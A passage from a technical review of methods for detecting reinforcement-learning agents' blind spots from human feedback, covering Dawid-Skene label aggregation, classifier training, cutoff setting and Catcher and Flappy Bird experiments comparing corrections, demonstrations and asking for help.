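A fixed row also makes mistaken corrections permanent. If an overseer wrongly interrupted one acceptable action in a hundred, 63 percent of safe observations would carry a false mark after a hundred visits each.

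Estimating both rows takes more labels per observation. If every observation has two labels, the record contains only two independent quantities, the share of observations with one unacceptable label and the share with two. These can determine *p* and *b*, but not *e* as well. With one label per observation, even the fixed-row version can't be estimated. If 4 percent of the labels are unacceptable, 10 percent of the observations could be blind spots where the agent fails in 40 percent of visits, or 40 percent could be blind spots where it fails in 10 percent.

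The method needs observations that recur, and raw camera images almost never do. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest grouping similar observations before combining their labels, but this would make the agent treat more different real situations as the same.

### What the estimate assumes

*SURF* (2020), which builds on the algorithm to learn from users' responses to a classifier, explicitly assumes that users label independently of one another and that their error rates don't depend on the item. The corresponding assumptions in blind-spot detection are both doubtful: that repeated labels for an observation are independent, and that the error rate is the same for all blind spots.

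Consecutive steps of a run are not independent. Suppose that in the worked example, all four mismatches came from a single lane change and all six matches from one stretch of steady driving. The labels would then provide evidence closer to that of two independent labels than ten. Counting them as one mismatch and one match would give a probability of 40 percent instead of 85.

The algorithm assumes the same failure rate for every blind spot, which makes its estimates inaccurate when failures are rare. Suppose the agent fails in 40 percent of visits to most blind spots, but at one of them it fails only when the vehicle is an ambulance, which is one time in a hundred. With a prior of 0.2, the probability that this observation is a blind spot should be 18 percent after ten visits without a failure. The algorithm applies the 40 percent rate and gets 0.15 percent. It therefore badly underestimates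 this probability for the blind spots that feedback is least likely to expose.

Singer and colleagues make the same criticism in general terms, that the Dawid-Skene algorithm lets error rates vary by class but not by how hard an item is. Their model gives each item a difficulty, which may differ by class. On 33 crowdsourced datasets, it consistently found a larger share of the rare-class items than the methods they compared it with. Those datasets contained images and text labeled by many people, so it is unclear how much the change would help with a single overseer.

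Ramakrishnan and colleagues also simplify the original algorithm by estimating one confusion matrix for all labels instead of a separate one for each observer. That is reasonable with one simulated overseer, but if a strict person and a lenient one both gave feedback, the matrix would describe neither person. Paun, Carpenter and colleagues, in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* (2018), compared six models of this family and found that those that distinguish between annotators generally did better. They also found that giving each person an entirely separate set of rates can overfit, which is a risk when some people have labeled few examples.

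### Training the classifier

The system has estimates only for observations that came up during feedback. To extend them to other observations, it trains a predictor on each observation's more probable class, weighted by the algorithm's confidence in that class. The observation at 85 percent is labeled a blind spot with a weight of 0.85. An observation with three unacceptable labels in ten is labeled safe with a weight of 0.52.

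The weights make doubtful verdicts count less than firm ones, but they lose some information. The observation with a weight of 0.52 is almost equally likely to belong to either class, yet it enters the training data only as a safe example. Entering it once in each class, with a weight of 0.52 for safe and 0.48 for the other, would have preserved the uncertainty.

The classifier is a random forest, a large set of decision trees. Each tree learns from a different random sample of the data and divides the observations by one feature at a time, for instance by a vehicle's size and then by its color. The forest's score for a new observation combines the outputs of all its trees. In Catcher, the falling-fruit game, the only features are the horizontal positions of the paddle and the fruit and the height of the fruit. (Ramakrishnan, in *Error discovery through human-AI collaboration* (2019), takes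 up the separate case of features that an agent can perceive but ignores.)

If 2 percent of the observations are blind spots, a forest that labels every observation safe is 98 percent accurate but detects none of them. To prevent this, the group oversamples the blind spots, repeating those examples until the two classes are the same size.

They choose the forest's settings by random search. For each combination of settings they divide the data into three parts, train on two and test on the remaining one, and rotate until each part has served as the test. They keep the combination with the highest average F1 score, defined as

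> F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision is the share of flagged observations that are blind spots, and recall is the share of blind spots that the forest flags. Both are measured here against the Dawid-Skene estimates because the true classes are unknown. If the estimates are wrong, the search favors the forest that best reproduces their errors.

If the copying comes before the three-way split, copies of one blind spot land in both the training and test parts, and a forest that has only memorized it scores well. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (Liu, 2026) avoids this in a set of oversampling experiments by resampling only the training part.

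### Setting the cutoff

Oversampling inflates the forest's scores because it makes blind spots half of the training data. If their real share is 10 percent, balancing the classes multiplies the predicted odds of a blind spot by nine. An observation with a true probability of 30 percent gets a score of about 0.79, and a cutoff of 0.5 would flag every observation with a true probability above 10 percent.

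Ramakrishnan and colleagues compensate by moving the cutoff. For the final round of training, they set aside 30 percent of the labeled observations, oversample the rest and train the forest on them. They then score the held-out observations and look for the cutoff that flags a share equal to the prior from the Dawid-Skene step. If 300 observations are held out and the prior is 0.2, the cutoff goes just below the 60th-highest score.

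Random forests don't follow the formula for reversing the ninefold inflation closely enough to rely on it, although using it would be simpler. *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (2024) studied forests trained on data balanced by discarding common cases. It found that the average prediction shifted with the forest's settings, including the number of features considered at each split.

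The group calls moving the cutoff "calibration", but the word usually means adjusting the scores themselves, so that three in ten observations with a score of 0.3 are blind spots. Moving the cutoff leaves the scores inflated. That doesn't matter if the agent only needs a yes or no, but the group also wants to weigh the likelihood of an error against the burden of asking for help. An agent that treated a score of 79 percent as the true likelihood would ask far too often.

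Liu's experiments suggest that fitting a correction curve on held-out data can repair the distortion from oversampling with little extra work. Across five datasets and two kinds of tree ensemble, random oversampling raised the average gap between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies only from 0.052 to 0.064. For SMOTE, a related method that adds synthetic rare cases instead of copies, a correction curve reduced the gap from 0.061 to 0.021. However, fitting the curve requires correct held-out labels, and in this setting the labels are themselves estimates.

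Oversampling may be unnecessary. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of the method, reports that resampling usually left clinical prediction models no better at telling the classes apart, and that tuning the cutoff brings the same gain without distorting the probabilities. Liu did find that random oversampling slightly improved ranking, raising the area under the ROC curve (AUC) from 0.850 to 0.863, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The blind-spot system already adjusts its cutoff, so it probably gains little from oversampling.

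A wrong prior does more harm because the cutoff is set directly from it. This step uses the scores of the observations set aside but not their labels, so it cannot reveal the mistake. Suppose 60 of the 300 observations are blind spots but the algorithm estimates a share of 5 percent. The cutoff then flags only 15 observations and misses at least 45 blind spots, however well the forest ranks the observations. If the estimate is 40 percent, the cutoff flags 120 observations, and at least 60 are false alarms.

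Ramakrishnan and colleagues encountered the first of these problems in Catcher, using 50,000 labels from a simulated demonstrator who chose acceptable actions but not always the best ones. The Dawid-Skene step classified 93 percent of the observations correctly, and the forest ranked them with an AUC of 0.96. But the estimated share of blind spots was too low, which made the cutoff very high. The agent asked for help only about 15 percent of the time, and its reward fell as the label budget grew. When the group supplied the true share instead, the agent performed well, but nobody would know the true share outside an experiment.

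The overseer can't predict how often the agent will ask for help from the prior alone, even if it is correct, because the prior is a share of distinct observations rather than of time. For example, if the observation of a big white car nearby is above the cutoff, an agent that spends half its day near big white cars will ask for help half the day.

### Comparison with simpler ways of combining labels

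To measure what the Dawid-Skene step contributes, the group replaced it with each of two alternatives and kept the training and cutoff steps unchanged. One was a majority vote for each observation. The other, "all labels", gave the forest every label as a separate example, so an observation with four unacceptable labels in ten appeared in the training data six times as safe and four times as a blind spot.

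They ran the full comparison 25 times in Catcher, with a range of label budgets and both a strict and a lenient simulated overseer. They used only random situations with comparison and unreviewed demonstrations, the two kinds of feedback that contain action mismatches. They measured F1 on the labeled observations, weighting each by how often the simulation-trained policy visits it.

With random situations, Dawid-Skene did much better than either alternative, whether the overseer was strict or lenient. Majority voting classified most observations as safe. The group attributes the poor result for "all labels" to a bad estimate of how common blind spots are. The share of unacceptable labels is a poor estimate of this. If a fifth of the observations are blind spots and the agent fails in a tenth of the visits to each, only 2 percent of accurate labels are unacceptable.

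A simulation in another field gave a similar result. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated three, five or seven annotators per item. Over 60 runs, Dawid-Skene was six to seven percentage points more accurate than a majority vote at recovering the true labels. The lead grew to between 8.7 and 10.8 points when annotators missed positives more often than they raised false ones, which resembles a blind spot that usually looks safe. It was only 3.0 to 3.5 points when no annotators were adversarial. The blind-spot version uses one matrix for everybody, so it can't benefit from identifying unreliable people.

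Majority vote is a weak baseline because the definition of a blind spot already rules out a threshold of one-half. A lower fixed threshold, such as flagging any observation with at least a quarter of its labels unacceptable, would have tested whether estimating the error rates is worthwhile. For corrections and reviewed demonstrations, an even simpler rule is to flag every observation with at least one unacceptable label. As long as the prior is below one-half, the fixed-row algorithm flags exactly the same visited observations. It also gives a confidence for each visited observation with no unacceptable labels and estimates the overall share of blind spots.

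All three methods did worse with demonstrations than with random situations. Dawid-Skene still did well against the alternatives when the overseer was strict. With a lenient overseer, it only tied with the majority vote but remained well ahead of "all labels". The trends were similar in Flappy Bird.

When the overseer is lenient, blind spots are rarer and harmless mismatches are more common. The algorithm sorts observations by how often they receive "unacceptable" labels, so a harmless difference in driving habits can get a higher probability than a rare danger.

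## Experiments that compare feedback types with a simulated overseer

Ramakrishnan and colleagues compared the five types of feedback in two video games, Catcher and Flappy Bird, with a program acting as the overseer. The agent learned its policy in one version of each game, which served as the simulator, and a modified version stood in for the real world. Because the group wrote both versions, they could work out which observations were blind spots and score the trained models against the truth, which nobody could do on a real road.

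### Two games and a programmed overseer

In Catcher, each fruit starts at a random position at the top of the screen and falls straight down at a constant speed. At every step the paddle moves left, moves right or stays put. In the simulator, the reward for a step is the width of the screen minus the horizontal distance between paddle and fruit, so the agent learns to get under every fruit. The real version works the same way on the left side of the screen. On the right side, each fruit has a fixed chance of being bad, and the agent can't tell which ones are bad. For a bad fruit, the reward is the distance itself, so moving away is better, and there is a 100-point penalty if the paddle is directly below the fruit.

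In Flappy Bird, the agent observes the heights of the upper and lower pipes, the bird's height and velocity, and the distance to the pipes. It can fly up or do nothing and let the bird fall. The agent earns 10 points for passing a pipe, loses 10 for crashing, and earns 0.1 each time it flies above a certain height. In the real version, some pipes are copper. Near those, the agent earns the 0.1 for flying low and loses 100 points for flying high.

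The group trained another agent in the real version, with the missing feature included, to get the value of every action in every situation. The overseer used these values to choose the best action and judge the others. The strict overseer accepted only the best action, and the lenient one rejected only the worst 5 percent of mistakes in Catcher and the worst 30 percent in Flappy Bird. The group chose these percentages so that the lenient overseer would match intuition, for instance by rejecting moves that put the paddle too close to a bad fruit.

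### Separating coverage from label noise

The group scored each blind-spot model by F1, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect model. These are the scores for Catcher, where "seen" observations came up during feedback and "unseen" ones did not:

| Feedback | Strict, seen | Strict, unseen | Lenient, seen | Lenient, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random situation with judgment | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.825 | 0.700 |
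| Random situation with comparison | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.837 | 0.833 |
| Reviewed demonstration | 0.476 | 0.453 | 0.084 | 0.152 |
| Demonstration | 0.487 | 0.477 | 0.209 | 0.274 |
| Correction | 0.478 | 0.461 | 0.636 | 0.520 |

The experiments in the table have a factorial design, except for one empty cell in the grid of feedback types. They vary three factors in combination (who picks the situations, what the label records and how strict the overseer is) so that researchers can measure the effect of each.

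With a strict overseer, label noise almost disappears, since any action that differs from the best one is unacceptable. The random types scored about 0.99, and the other three scored between 0.45 and 0.49. The two groups differ mainly in which situations came up, so coverage accounts for nearly all of the gap in scores. Demonstrations and corrections scored almost the same, as expected from the formal analysis of strict overseers.

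Poor coverage lowers the score even on seen observations, because an observation counts as seen once any situation that produces it has occurred. For example, a paddle under a fruit counts as seen even though the demonstrator only moves under good fruits.

With a lenient overseer, the three feedback types that record judgments differ only in coverage. On seen observations, the score was 0.825 for random situations, 0.636 for corrections and 0.084 for reviewed demonstrations. A score of 0.636 requires precision and recall of at least 47 percent each, while a score of 0.084 means that at least one of them is 8.4 percent or lower.

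Changing only the labels, from noisy comparisons to accurate judgments, had a smaller effect and lowered the score. On seen observations, the score fell from 0.837 to 0.825 for random situations and from 0.209 to 0.084 for demonstrations. On unseen observations, it fell by 0.133 and 0.122, respectively. With random situations, the Dawid-Skene step can remove most of the noise by itself, so accurate judgments add little. For demonstrations, the group attributes the drop to reviews leaving too few "unacceptable" labels, which distorts the estimated share of blind spots used to set the cutoff.

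The table gives no error margins, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The "seen" scores also come from different tests, because a model trained on corrections is tested on observations from the agent's own runs, while a model trained on demonstrations is tested on observations from the demonstrator's. On unseen observations, however, the order was the same, with corrections well ahead of demonstrations and reviewed demonstrations last. Comparing a strict score with a lenient one is less informative, since the overseer's standard determines which observations are blind spots.

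The scores would have been easier to interpret alongside a trivial baseline, such as a model that flags every observation. If a share *b* of the observations are blind spots, that model has a precision of *b* and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2*b*/(1 + *b*). With a strict overseer, nearly every observation of a fruit on the right-hand side of Catcher should be a blind spot, because the fruit may be bad and the agent heads for it anyway. If that side is half of the screen, flagging everything would score about 0.67, well above the scores for demonstrations and corrections. The score of 0.636 for corrections with a lenient overseer is more impressive. Flagging everything would match it only if 47 percent of the observations were blind spots, which is probably far more than there are when the overseer rejects just the worst 5 percent of mistakes.

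### Letting the agent ask for help

The purpose of the blind-spot model is to help the agent act, so the group also tested it in play. The agent follows its simulation-trained policy in the real version of the game. Whenever the model's score for an observation is above the cutoff, the agent asks the overseer for the best action, takes it, and then goes back to its own policy. The group compared this agent with one that never asks and one that always asks. These are the results for Flappy Bird, with the percentage of the time that the agent asked:

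| Agent | Strict: reward | Strict: asks | Lenient: reward | Lenient: asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always asks | 12.69 | 100% | 12.66 | 100% |
| Never asks | −318.77 | 0% | −316.17 | 0% |
| Reviewed demonstrations | −151.15 | 25% | −373.46 | 5% |
| Demonstrations | −197.84 | 20% | −186.46 | 23% |
| Corrections | −147.21 | 21% | −125.44 | 14% |

With a lenient overseer, corrections did best. They closed 58 percent of the gap between never asking and always asking, although the agent asked only 14 percent of the time. Demonstrations closed 39 percent of the gap, with the agent asking 23 percent of the time.

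Asking more often should raise the reward almost automatically, because the overseer supplies the best action and asking carries no penalty. A fair baseline would therefore ask equally often but without a model. The experiments did not include one, but the first two rows of the table can be used to estimate the score of a rough substitute, an agent that decides at random before each game whether to ask always or never. If games are equally long, this agent would average about −270 when it asks in 14 percent of games, compared with −125 for corrections, and about −240 when it asks in 23 percent, compared with −186 for demonstrations. With a strict overseer, all three feedback types scored between 55 and 102 points higher than this substitute. The models therefore not only made the agent ask often but also directed its questions to places where help was valuable.

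Still, the best of these agents was far from safe. If the rewards are averages per game, its reward of −125 means it typically incurred at least one 100-point penalty for flying high near copper.

In 2018, Ramakrishnan and colleagues wrote of their Catcher results that an agent using the model earned more than one that never asks "across all feedback types". This is not true of Flappy Bird, where the agent scored −373 with reviewed demonstrations and a lenient overseer, 57 points worse than never asking.

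### Why accurate labels made the agent worse

The group traces this failure to the start of the flight, where review removes labels that happened to be useful, as it can in Catcher. The lenient reviewer accepts the agent's early climb toward a copper pipe, so the agent later climbs without asking and reaches heights that no demonstration covers.

This explains why the model was of little use, but an agent that asks for the best action 5 percent of the time should still do at least as well as one that never asks. The difference may be due to chance, or occasional help may do harm. For example, advice might save the bird from a crash and so give it time to fly high past more copper pipes. The best action is also best only if the right actions follow it, and the agent returns to its own policy at the next step.

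The reviewer's judgments rest on the same assumption, because an action's value is the reward from taking it and then playing optimally. This agent will not play optimally near a bad fruit. Suppose a bad fruit in Catcher is five steps from the ground, and the paddle is five columns to its left with plenty of room to move. Moving away at every step gives distances of 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10, for a total reward of 40. Moving toward the fruit once and then away gives 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, for a total of 30. The overseer therefore counts the first step toward the fruit as a loss of 10 points, which a lenient overseer may well accept. But the agent will keep going until it is under the fruit. Its rewards are then 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, minus the penalty of 100, for a total of −90, which is 130 points less than if it had moved away at every step.

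The failure of reviewed demonstrations may therefore come partly from how the group defined "acceptable". A reviewer who judged each action by what this agent would do next would reject the first step toward the fruit but still accept mismatches that don't lead to danger. A person who knows that the agent can't recognize bad fruits might review it this way. The experiments did not include such a reviewer, so they do not show that review is harmful in general.

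### Why a poor F1 can go with a good reward

By contrast, unreviewed demonstrations in Catcher with a lenient overseer gave a far lower F1 than corrections, but the agent earned more reward with them and asked more often. In a run with 50,000 labels from an optimal demonstrator, the Dawid-Skene step classified only 48 percent of the observations correctly. The trained model had an F1 of 0.134 on seen observations and ranked observations little better than chance, with an AUC of 0.6. The agent still averaged a reward of 45, fairly close to the best possible, and asked 29 percent of the time.

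The reason is that the algorithm had not learned the distinction the group wanted. On the left side of the screen, where the game matches the simulator, the demonstrator and the agent always agree. On the right side, they often disagree even where the agent's action is acceptable. The algorithm treated every observation with at least one mismatch as a blind spot, and many of these count as false alarms in the F1 score. But when the agent asked for help there, the overseer told it to move away from the bad fruit, so it never got close enough to be in danger.

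F1 treats the observations as a fixed list, but during play the agent's questions change which observations come next. An agent that asked at every disagreement with the demonstrator would behave exactly like the demonstrator and earn the best possible reward, even if a lenient overseer considered every question unnecessary. Conversely, a model that finds nearly all blind spots is of little use if it misses the one that the agent passes through in every game.

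A high reward in this test is therefore weak evidence that the model has located the blind spots. An engineer trying to find out which feature the agent lacks would learn little from a model that flags most of one side of the screen. The agent also has to ask more questions to be safer. Ramakrishnan and colleagues gave precision and recall equal weight when training their models, and they note that a designer could change the cutoff to accept more questions where mistakes are more serious.

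### Carrying corrections forward

Corrections worked less well than demonstrations in Catcher because some games begin with the paddle already close to a bad fruit, and corrected runs provide no labels for those positions. A model trained on judgments of uncorrected play did much better, but such data would be unsafe to collect outside a game.

In 2020 they found a way to estimate the missing labels instead. The agent collects corrections as usual, then uses the same data to estimate a transition model, which gives the probability of each possible next observation after a given observation and action. For every observation where the overseer stepped in, the system predicts which observations the agent would have reached over the next few steps and labels those unacceptable too. They also suggested a version that looks further ahead and gives more distant observations weaker labels.

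In Catcher, the agent then did about as well as it did with the labels from uncorrected play. In Flappy Bird, the agent already got much more reward with ordinary corrections than by never asking, and it asked about 15 percent of the time. The added labels brought its reward closer to that of always asking.

The transition model has to predict what happens in a region that corrected runs avoid. This is easy in Catcher. The agent has often moved under good fruits, and bad fruits look the same to it and fall the same way, so what it learned from good fruits applies to bad ones. The same should be true in Flappy Bird if the copper pipes' wind affects only the score, as the group's description of the rewards suggests. The method would have more trouble where the missing feature changes how things move. For example, a car that learned its transition model mostly on dry roads would predict the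 wrong path after a correction on ice.

Estimated labels can also contain errors that real corrections from an accurate overseer can't. If the agent makes a single bad move that it would have recovered from by itself, the next few observations are wrongly labeled unacceptable. A fixed safe row in the Dawid-Skene step would then turn each of those labels into a permanent false alarm. Ramakrishnan and colleagues accept a few false alarms because the result is a slightly more cautious agent.

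### Adding corrections to demonstrations

Reviewing the mismatches had made demonstrations less useful, so the group looked for a way to add new situations instead. They imagined a developer who already has some demonstrations and can ask a person to monitor the agent for a short session. In Catcher, they held the number of demonstration labels at 250 and added increasing numbers of correction labels. F1 on seen observations improved considerably, as did the reward in the ask-for-help test, where they also carried the corrections forward. In Flappy Bird, they started with 1,000 demonstration labels, and adding corrections also raised the reward.

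The experiments compared the mixture with demonstrations alone, and corrections are evidently worth adding to demonstrations. Testing whether demonstrations are worth adding to corrections would require a comparison with corrections alone. In Catcher, the ask-for-help comparison also changed both the new situations and the labels carried forward, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

The order in which an agent receives demonstrations and corrections may also matter. Anand and Saisubramanian tested types of feedback singly and in pairs in a simulated study of side effects. Corrections alone prevented side effects with less feedback than the other types, and demonstrations alone were less effective. In a task where the agent pushes a box past hazards, giving demonstrations before corrections led to fewer or milder side effects with less feedback. In a task where the agent can't avoid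 breaking some vases, it did better with corrections first. Anand and Saisubramanian conclude that a designer often can't identify the right order in advance, and their system chooses the next type of feedback as it goes.

### Results from other simulations

With a lenient overseer, demonstrations earned more than corrections in Catcher but less in Flappy Bird. Ramakrishnan and colleagues conclude that the better type of feedback depends on the domain, but two games are too few to establish which features of the domain matter. One plausible factor is how often a task starts close to danger, since that is where corrections lacked labels.

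The closest later comparison is by Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), who taught agents to avoid side effects in two simulated worlds, both 15-by-15 grids. In one, the agent pushes a box and can damage the surfaces it crosses. In the other, the agent drives through puddles, which is worse when it splashes a pedestrian. The agent learns a penalty for each action from feedback and then plans a new route, so the experiment measures the new policy's side effects rather than how well a model predicts blind spots.

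Corrections again needed few labels. Exact penalties or strict approval for random actions greatly reduced side effects after 500 labels. Demonstrations were better than no feedback but did not always minimize side effects, even as the budget grew. Saisubramanian and colleagues attribute this partly to demonstrations lacking information about situations the demonstrator never visited. The agent in these tests had all the features it needed, so this gap in coverage is a problem even when no features are missing. But when side effects were unavoidable, demonstrations did as well as the other feedback types.

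Corrections were probably somewhat more efficient in this experiment than they would be in the blind-spot setting. After each correction, the agent assumed that every action except the overseer's was unacceptable, so it got labels for several actions at once. A blind-spot model gets one label per correction, for the action that the agent would have taken.

Saisubramanian and colleagues also mapped how often each method collected labels in different parts of the driving world. Random situations covered the most area, which helped. Agents that learned by exploring on their own covered the least, but they often still learned enough because they stayed close to the route their original policy would take. A small set of situations can therefore be enough if it includes the ones the agent will meet. The main advantage of corrections is also that they come from situations the agent will meet.

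In another test, they removed the features that the side effects depended on, such as surface type. Labels for the same observation could then conflict, and the agent became worse at avoiding side effects. This supports the argument for predicting blind spots rather than updating a policy whose features are insufficient.

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) makes a much broader comparison, with six types of feedback in ten environments, including walking robots and highway driving, but it doesn't settle the question because of how the feedback was simulated. To simulate a correction, the researchers took a situation from the run of a partly or fully trained agent, let an expert program continue from there, and kept the result if it earned more reward than the original. They used the same expert runs as demonstrations, so these demonstrations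 begin in situations that agents had reached, unlike the demonstrations in Catcher. The study can compare what a learner gets from the two formats, and in one task, a simulated swimmer, demonstrations did best of all six types. But the design removes most of the difference in coverage that hurt demonstrations in Ramakrishnan and colleagues' experiments.

Rankings of methods on one group's test tasks may also change on another group's. Berthelot, Preux and Akrour (2026), in *When (and How) to Trust the Expert*, retested methods that let an agent consult an expert program during training. Earlier evaluations had each used a different benchmark and had not tested imperfect experts. On shared tasks with deliberately degraded experts, they found three kinds of failure that the earlier evaluations had missed. No method was best on every task, and each failed predictably outside the kind of task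 that suited it. They did not test blind-spot models, but the evaluation of those models has been similarly narrow, since both blind-spot papers relied on the same two games.

### A program in place of a person

Researchers have practical reasons to simulate feedback. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) mentions that human feedback requires a suitable interface, and that people's answers are delayed, variable and unreliable. A simulated overseer leaves out these difficulties. The program in Catcher and Flappy Bird identifies every situation correctly, responds before the agent's action takes effect and applies the same standard at every step. The experiments did include a demonstrator that chooses acceptable actions at random rather than the best ones, but this demonstrator still never does anything unacceptable.

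A program can also give feedback in every state, which people can't. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) compares a simulated adviser that covered every state with a person who covered about 5 percent of them. Without advice, the learning agent earned a total reward of 698. With advice given as certain, it earned 9,900 from the program and 8,051 from the person, so advice on a small share of the states produced most of the gain. When the experimenters set the uncertainty of both sources to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent still earned 7,974 with the program's advice but only 2,135 with the person's.

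Much of that difference probably comes from the amount of advice, since the same setting gave 6,121 when the person's advice covered about 10 percent of the states. A method tested with a program that labels everything can therefore look more robust to doubtful feedback than it would be with the amount of feedback a person is willing to give.

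## Experiments with demonstrators who make mistakes

The overseer in Catcher and Flappy Bird never did anything unacceptable, so every serious disagreement came from an error by the agent. People, however, overlook things, press the wrong button and perform badly in conditions they rarely meet. When a person and the agent choose different actions, either may have a blind spot, or the person may have slipped. Ramakrishnan's thesis distinguishes three cases. In the first, the agent cannot observe part of the world. In the second, the person errs because of a flawed view of the world or because of noise and lack of training. In the third, both perceive enough but pay attention to only some of it.

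### Demonstrators who choose any acceptable action

The mildest kind of imperfect demonstrator does nothing wrong but doesn't always do the best thing. Ramakrishnan and colleagues simulated one in Catcher with a program that picked at random among the acceptable actions at each step. In some runs they also cut the agent's simulator training short, so that its own policy was imperfect. These are the results after 50,000 labels from demonstrations:

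| Demonstrator | Agent's training | Observations classified correctly | F1, seen | F1, unseen | Reward | Asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best action | Full | 48% | 0.134 | 0.258 | 44.9 | 29% |
| Any acceptable action | Full | 93% | 0.628 | 0.396 | −9.7 | 15% |
| Best action | Cut short | 39% | 0.333 | 0.332 | 53.9 | 51% |
| Any acceptable action | Cut short | 94% | 0.481 | 0.295 | 17.7 | 9% |

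For a fully trained agent, the Dawid-Skene step classified almost twice as many observations correctly when the demonstrator was less careful. The trained model's AUC, which measures how well it ranks blind spots above safe observations, rose from 0.6 to 0.96, but the agent's reward fell from 44.9 to −9.7.

The improvement in the labels is easier to explain. Suppose half of the fruits on the right-hand side are bad. An optimal demonstrator moves away from the bad ones, while the agent heads for all of them, so their actions differ in half of the visits. This mismatch rate is the same for safe observations far from the fruit, where a lenient overseer would accept the agent's move, and for blind spots close to it, where the overseer would not. The algorithm could therefore only separate one side of the screen from the other.

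A demonstrator who picks at random among the acceptable moves will sometimes match the agent, but only where the agent's move is acceptable. If all three moves are acceptable, the demonstrator differs from the agent two-thirds of the time, on either side of the screen. At a blind spot, the demonstrator always differs when the fruit is bad and differs two-thirds of the time when it is good, so the rate is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 5/6. There are more mismatches overall, but their frequency now depends on whether the agent's action is acceptable. Telling a rate of 2/3 from one of 5/6 takes many labels, and in the experiments the optimal demonstrator did give better estimates when the label budget was small.

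This benefit depends on a kind of randomness that people's choices may lack. A driver who always changes lanes to pass trucks consistently disagrees with an agent that stays behind them, although both choices are fine. The simulated demonstrator also takes only acceptable actions. If a distracted driver, like the agent, fails to pull over for an ambulance, the agent records a match, which violates the assumption that matching actions are acceptable.

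### A good ranking with a bad cutoff

The reward fell because the algorithm underestimated how common blind spots are, which made the cutoff too high. This can happen even when the algorithm is highly accurate. If 130 of 1,000 observations are blind spots, and the algorithm misses 70 of them but makes no other mistakes, it is 93 percent accurate but estimates the share of blind spots at 6 percent instead of 13. Even a model that ranked every observation perfectly would then flag only 60 and miss the other 70 blind spots. With the optimal demonstrator, the algorithm overestimated how common blind spots are, and the agent was safer because it asked almost twice as often.

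When Ramakrishnan and colleagues gave both models the true share, the one trained on random acceptable demonstrations earned much more than the one trained on optimal demonstrations.

The group tried a mixture as a practical substitute for the true share of blind spots. They used 33 percent of the label budget for optimal demonstrations, only to estimate that share, and the other 67 percent for random acceptable demonstrations, to decide which observations were blind spots. The agent then earned much more than with random acceptable demonstrations alone.

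The mixture works partly because optimal demonstrations give a share that is too high, which makes the agent err on the side of caution. A developer could get a similar effect by lowering the cutoff by hand, and the group did not test whether the mixture does better. It is also unclear how a developer would get the two kinds of data from people, who can't be optimal on request and are unlikely to choose evenly among acceptable actions when asked to.

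### An agent with too little training

Cutting the agent's training short had a similar effect to the optimal demonstrator's misleading labels. In many safe situations, the undertrained agent always makes the same inferior move, which an optimal demonstrator never makes. Every label for those observations is therefore a mismatch, and the algorithm cannot recognize them as safe. The algorithm's estimate of the share of blind spots rose, and the agent asked for help half the time and earned a reward of 53.9, the highest of the four.

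The group concludes that performance was better with both imperfections than with either alone, but its figures support this only for label accuracy. The combined case had a lower F1 than the random demonstrator with a fully trained agent, and a much lower reward than the optimal demonstrator with an undertrained agent. The group also describes the resulting agent as conservative and quick to ask, but it asked in only 9 percent of steps, less often than any of the others, and its reward declined as the budget grew.

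Part of its advantage over the −9.7 in the second row may come from the game. Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out that a poorly trained agent loses less in Catcher when it never asks, because it doesn't reliably run under the bad fruit. There is no reason to expect a half-trained policy to be safer in driving.

### Assigning a disagreement to the agent or the person

Demonstrators with blind spots of their own require a different method, because some of their disagreements with the agent are their own mistakes. In *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2019) used the agent's features to decide which ones. They also changed the problem by studying an agent that perceives many features but has learned to ignore those that made no difference in the simulator. The missing feature is therefore in the agent's sensor data, and demonstrations can help identify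 it.

The person gives demonstrations only in conditions they are comfortable with. In the paper's example, the agent trains in a simulator that has trucks but no ambulances. The person knows what to do near an ambulance but dislikes driving among large trucks, so they demonstrate on roads without them.

The first step finds the features that the person uses and the agent ignores. The system fits a logistic regression, which predicts the person's action from a weighted sum of features, and discards every feature with a weight of zero. This removes distractors such as the color of the trees, which may differ between the simulator and the road but doesn't affect how the person drives. The system then tries removing the remaining features one at a time, and drops any that the model doesn't need to predict the person's action. For example, a camera-based car detector adds nothing if the agent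 already measures the distance to the car ahead with a proximity sensor.

The second step compares the agent's action with the one that the fitted model predicts for the person. Each comparison counts against the agent, the person or neither:

| Data | Comparison | Counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | The person's predicted action is worth much less than the agent's | Person |
| Demonstrations | The actions match | Neither |
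| Demonstrations | The actions differ and an ignored feature is active | Agent |
| Demonstrations | The actions differ and no ignored feature is active | Person |

A feature is active when its value is 1, for instance when an ambulance is close by in the next lane. The method assumes that the agent is right in the simulator, since the agent has trained there extensively.

The system treats mismatches with no active feature as random slips but still records them against the person. The paper illustrates why with a person who makes random errors in 20 percent of steps where the agent makes none. A system with no record of those errors would give the person and the agent control half of the time each, so one step in ten would contain a mistake that the agent alone would not have made.

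The rule fails when the agent perceives nothing that distinguishes the dangerous case. If an ambulance looks exactly like a big white car, no ignored feature is active, and the rule labels the agent safe however often the person pulls over. This is the original ambulance problem, so the 2019 method doesn't replace the earlier one. It covers the easier cases, where the agent perceives the distinguishing feature but ignores it. Ramakrishnan and colleagues say that if a noisy feature picks out 30 percent of ambulances, the system can learn to hand over control for those. It can't tell the other 70 percent from ordinary traffic.

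Consistent mistakes are also hard for this rule to catch, because the method can filter out slips that follow no pattern but has to treat a demonstrator's habits as correct. For example, a demonstrator who always brakes needlessly beside cyclists would give the cyclist feature a large weight. If the agent had learned to ignore cyclists, the system would then count every such mismatch as the agent's mistake.

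### Estimating how common each kind of blind spot is

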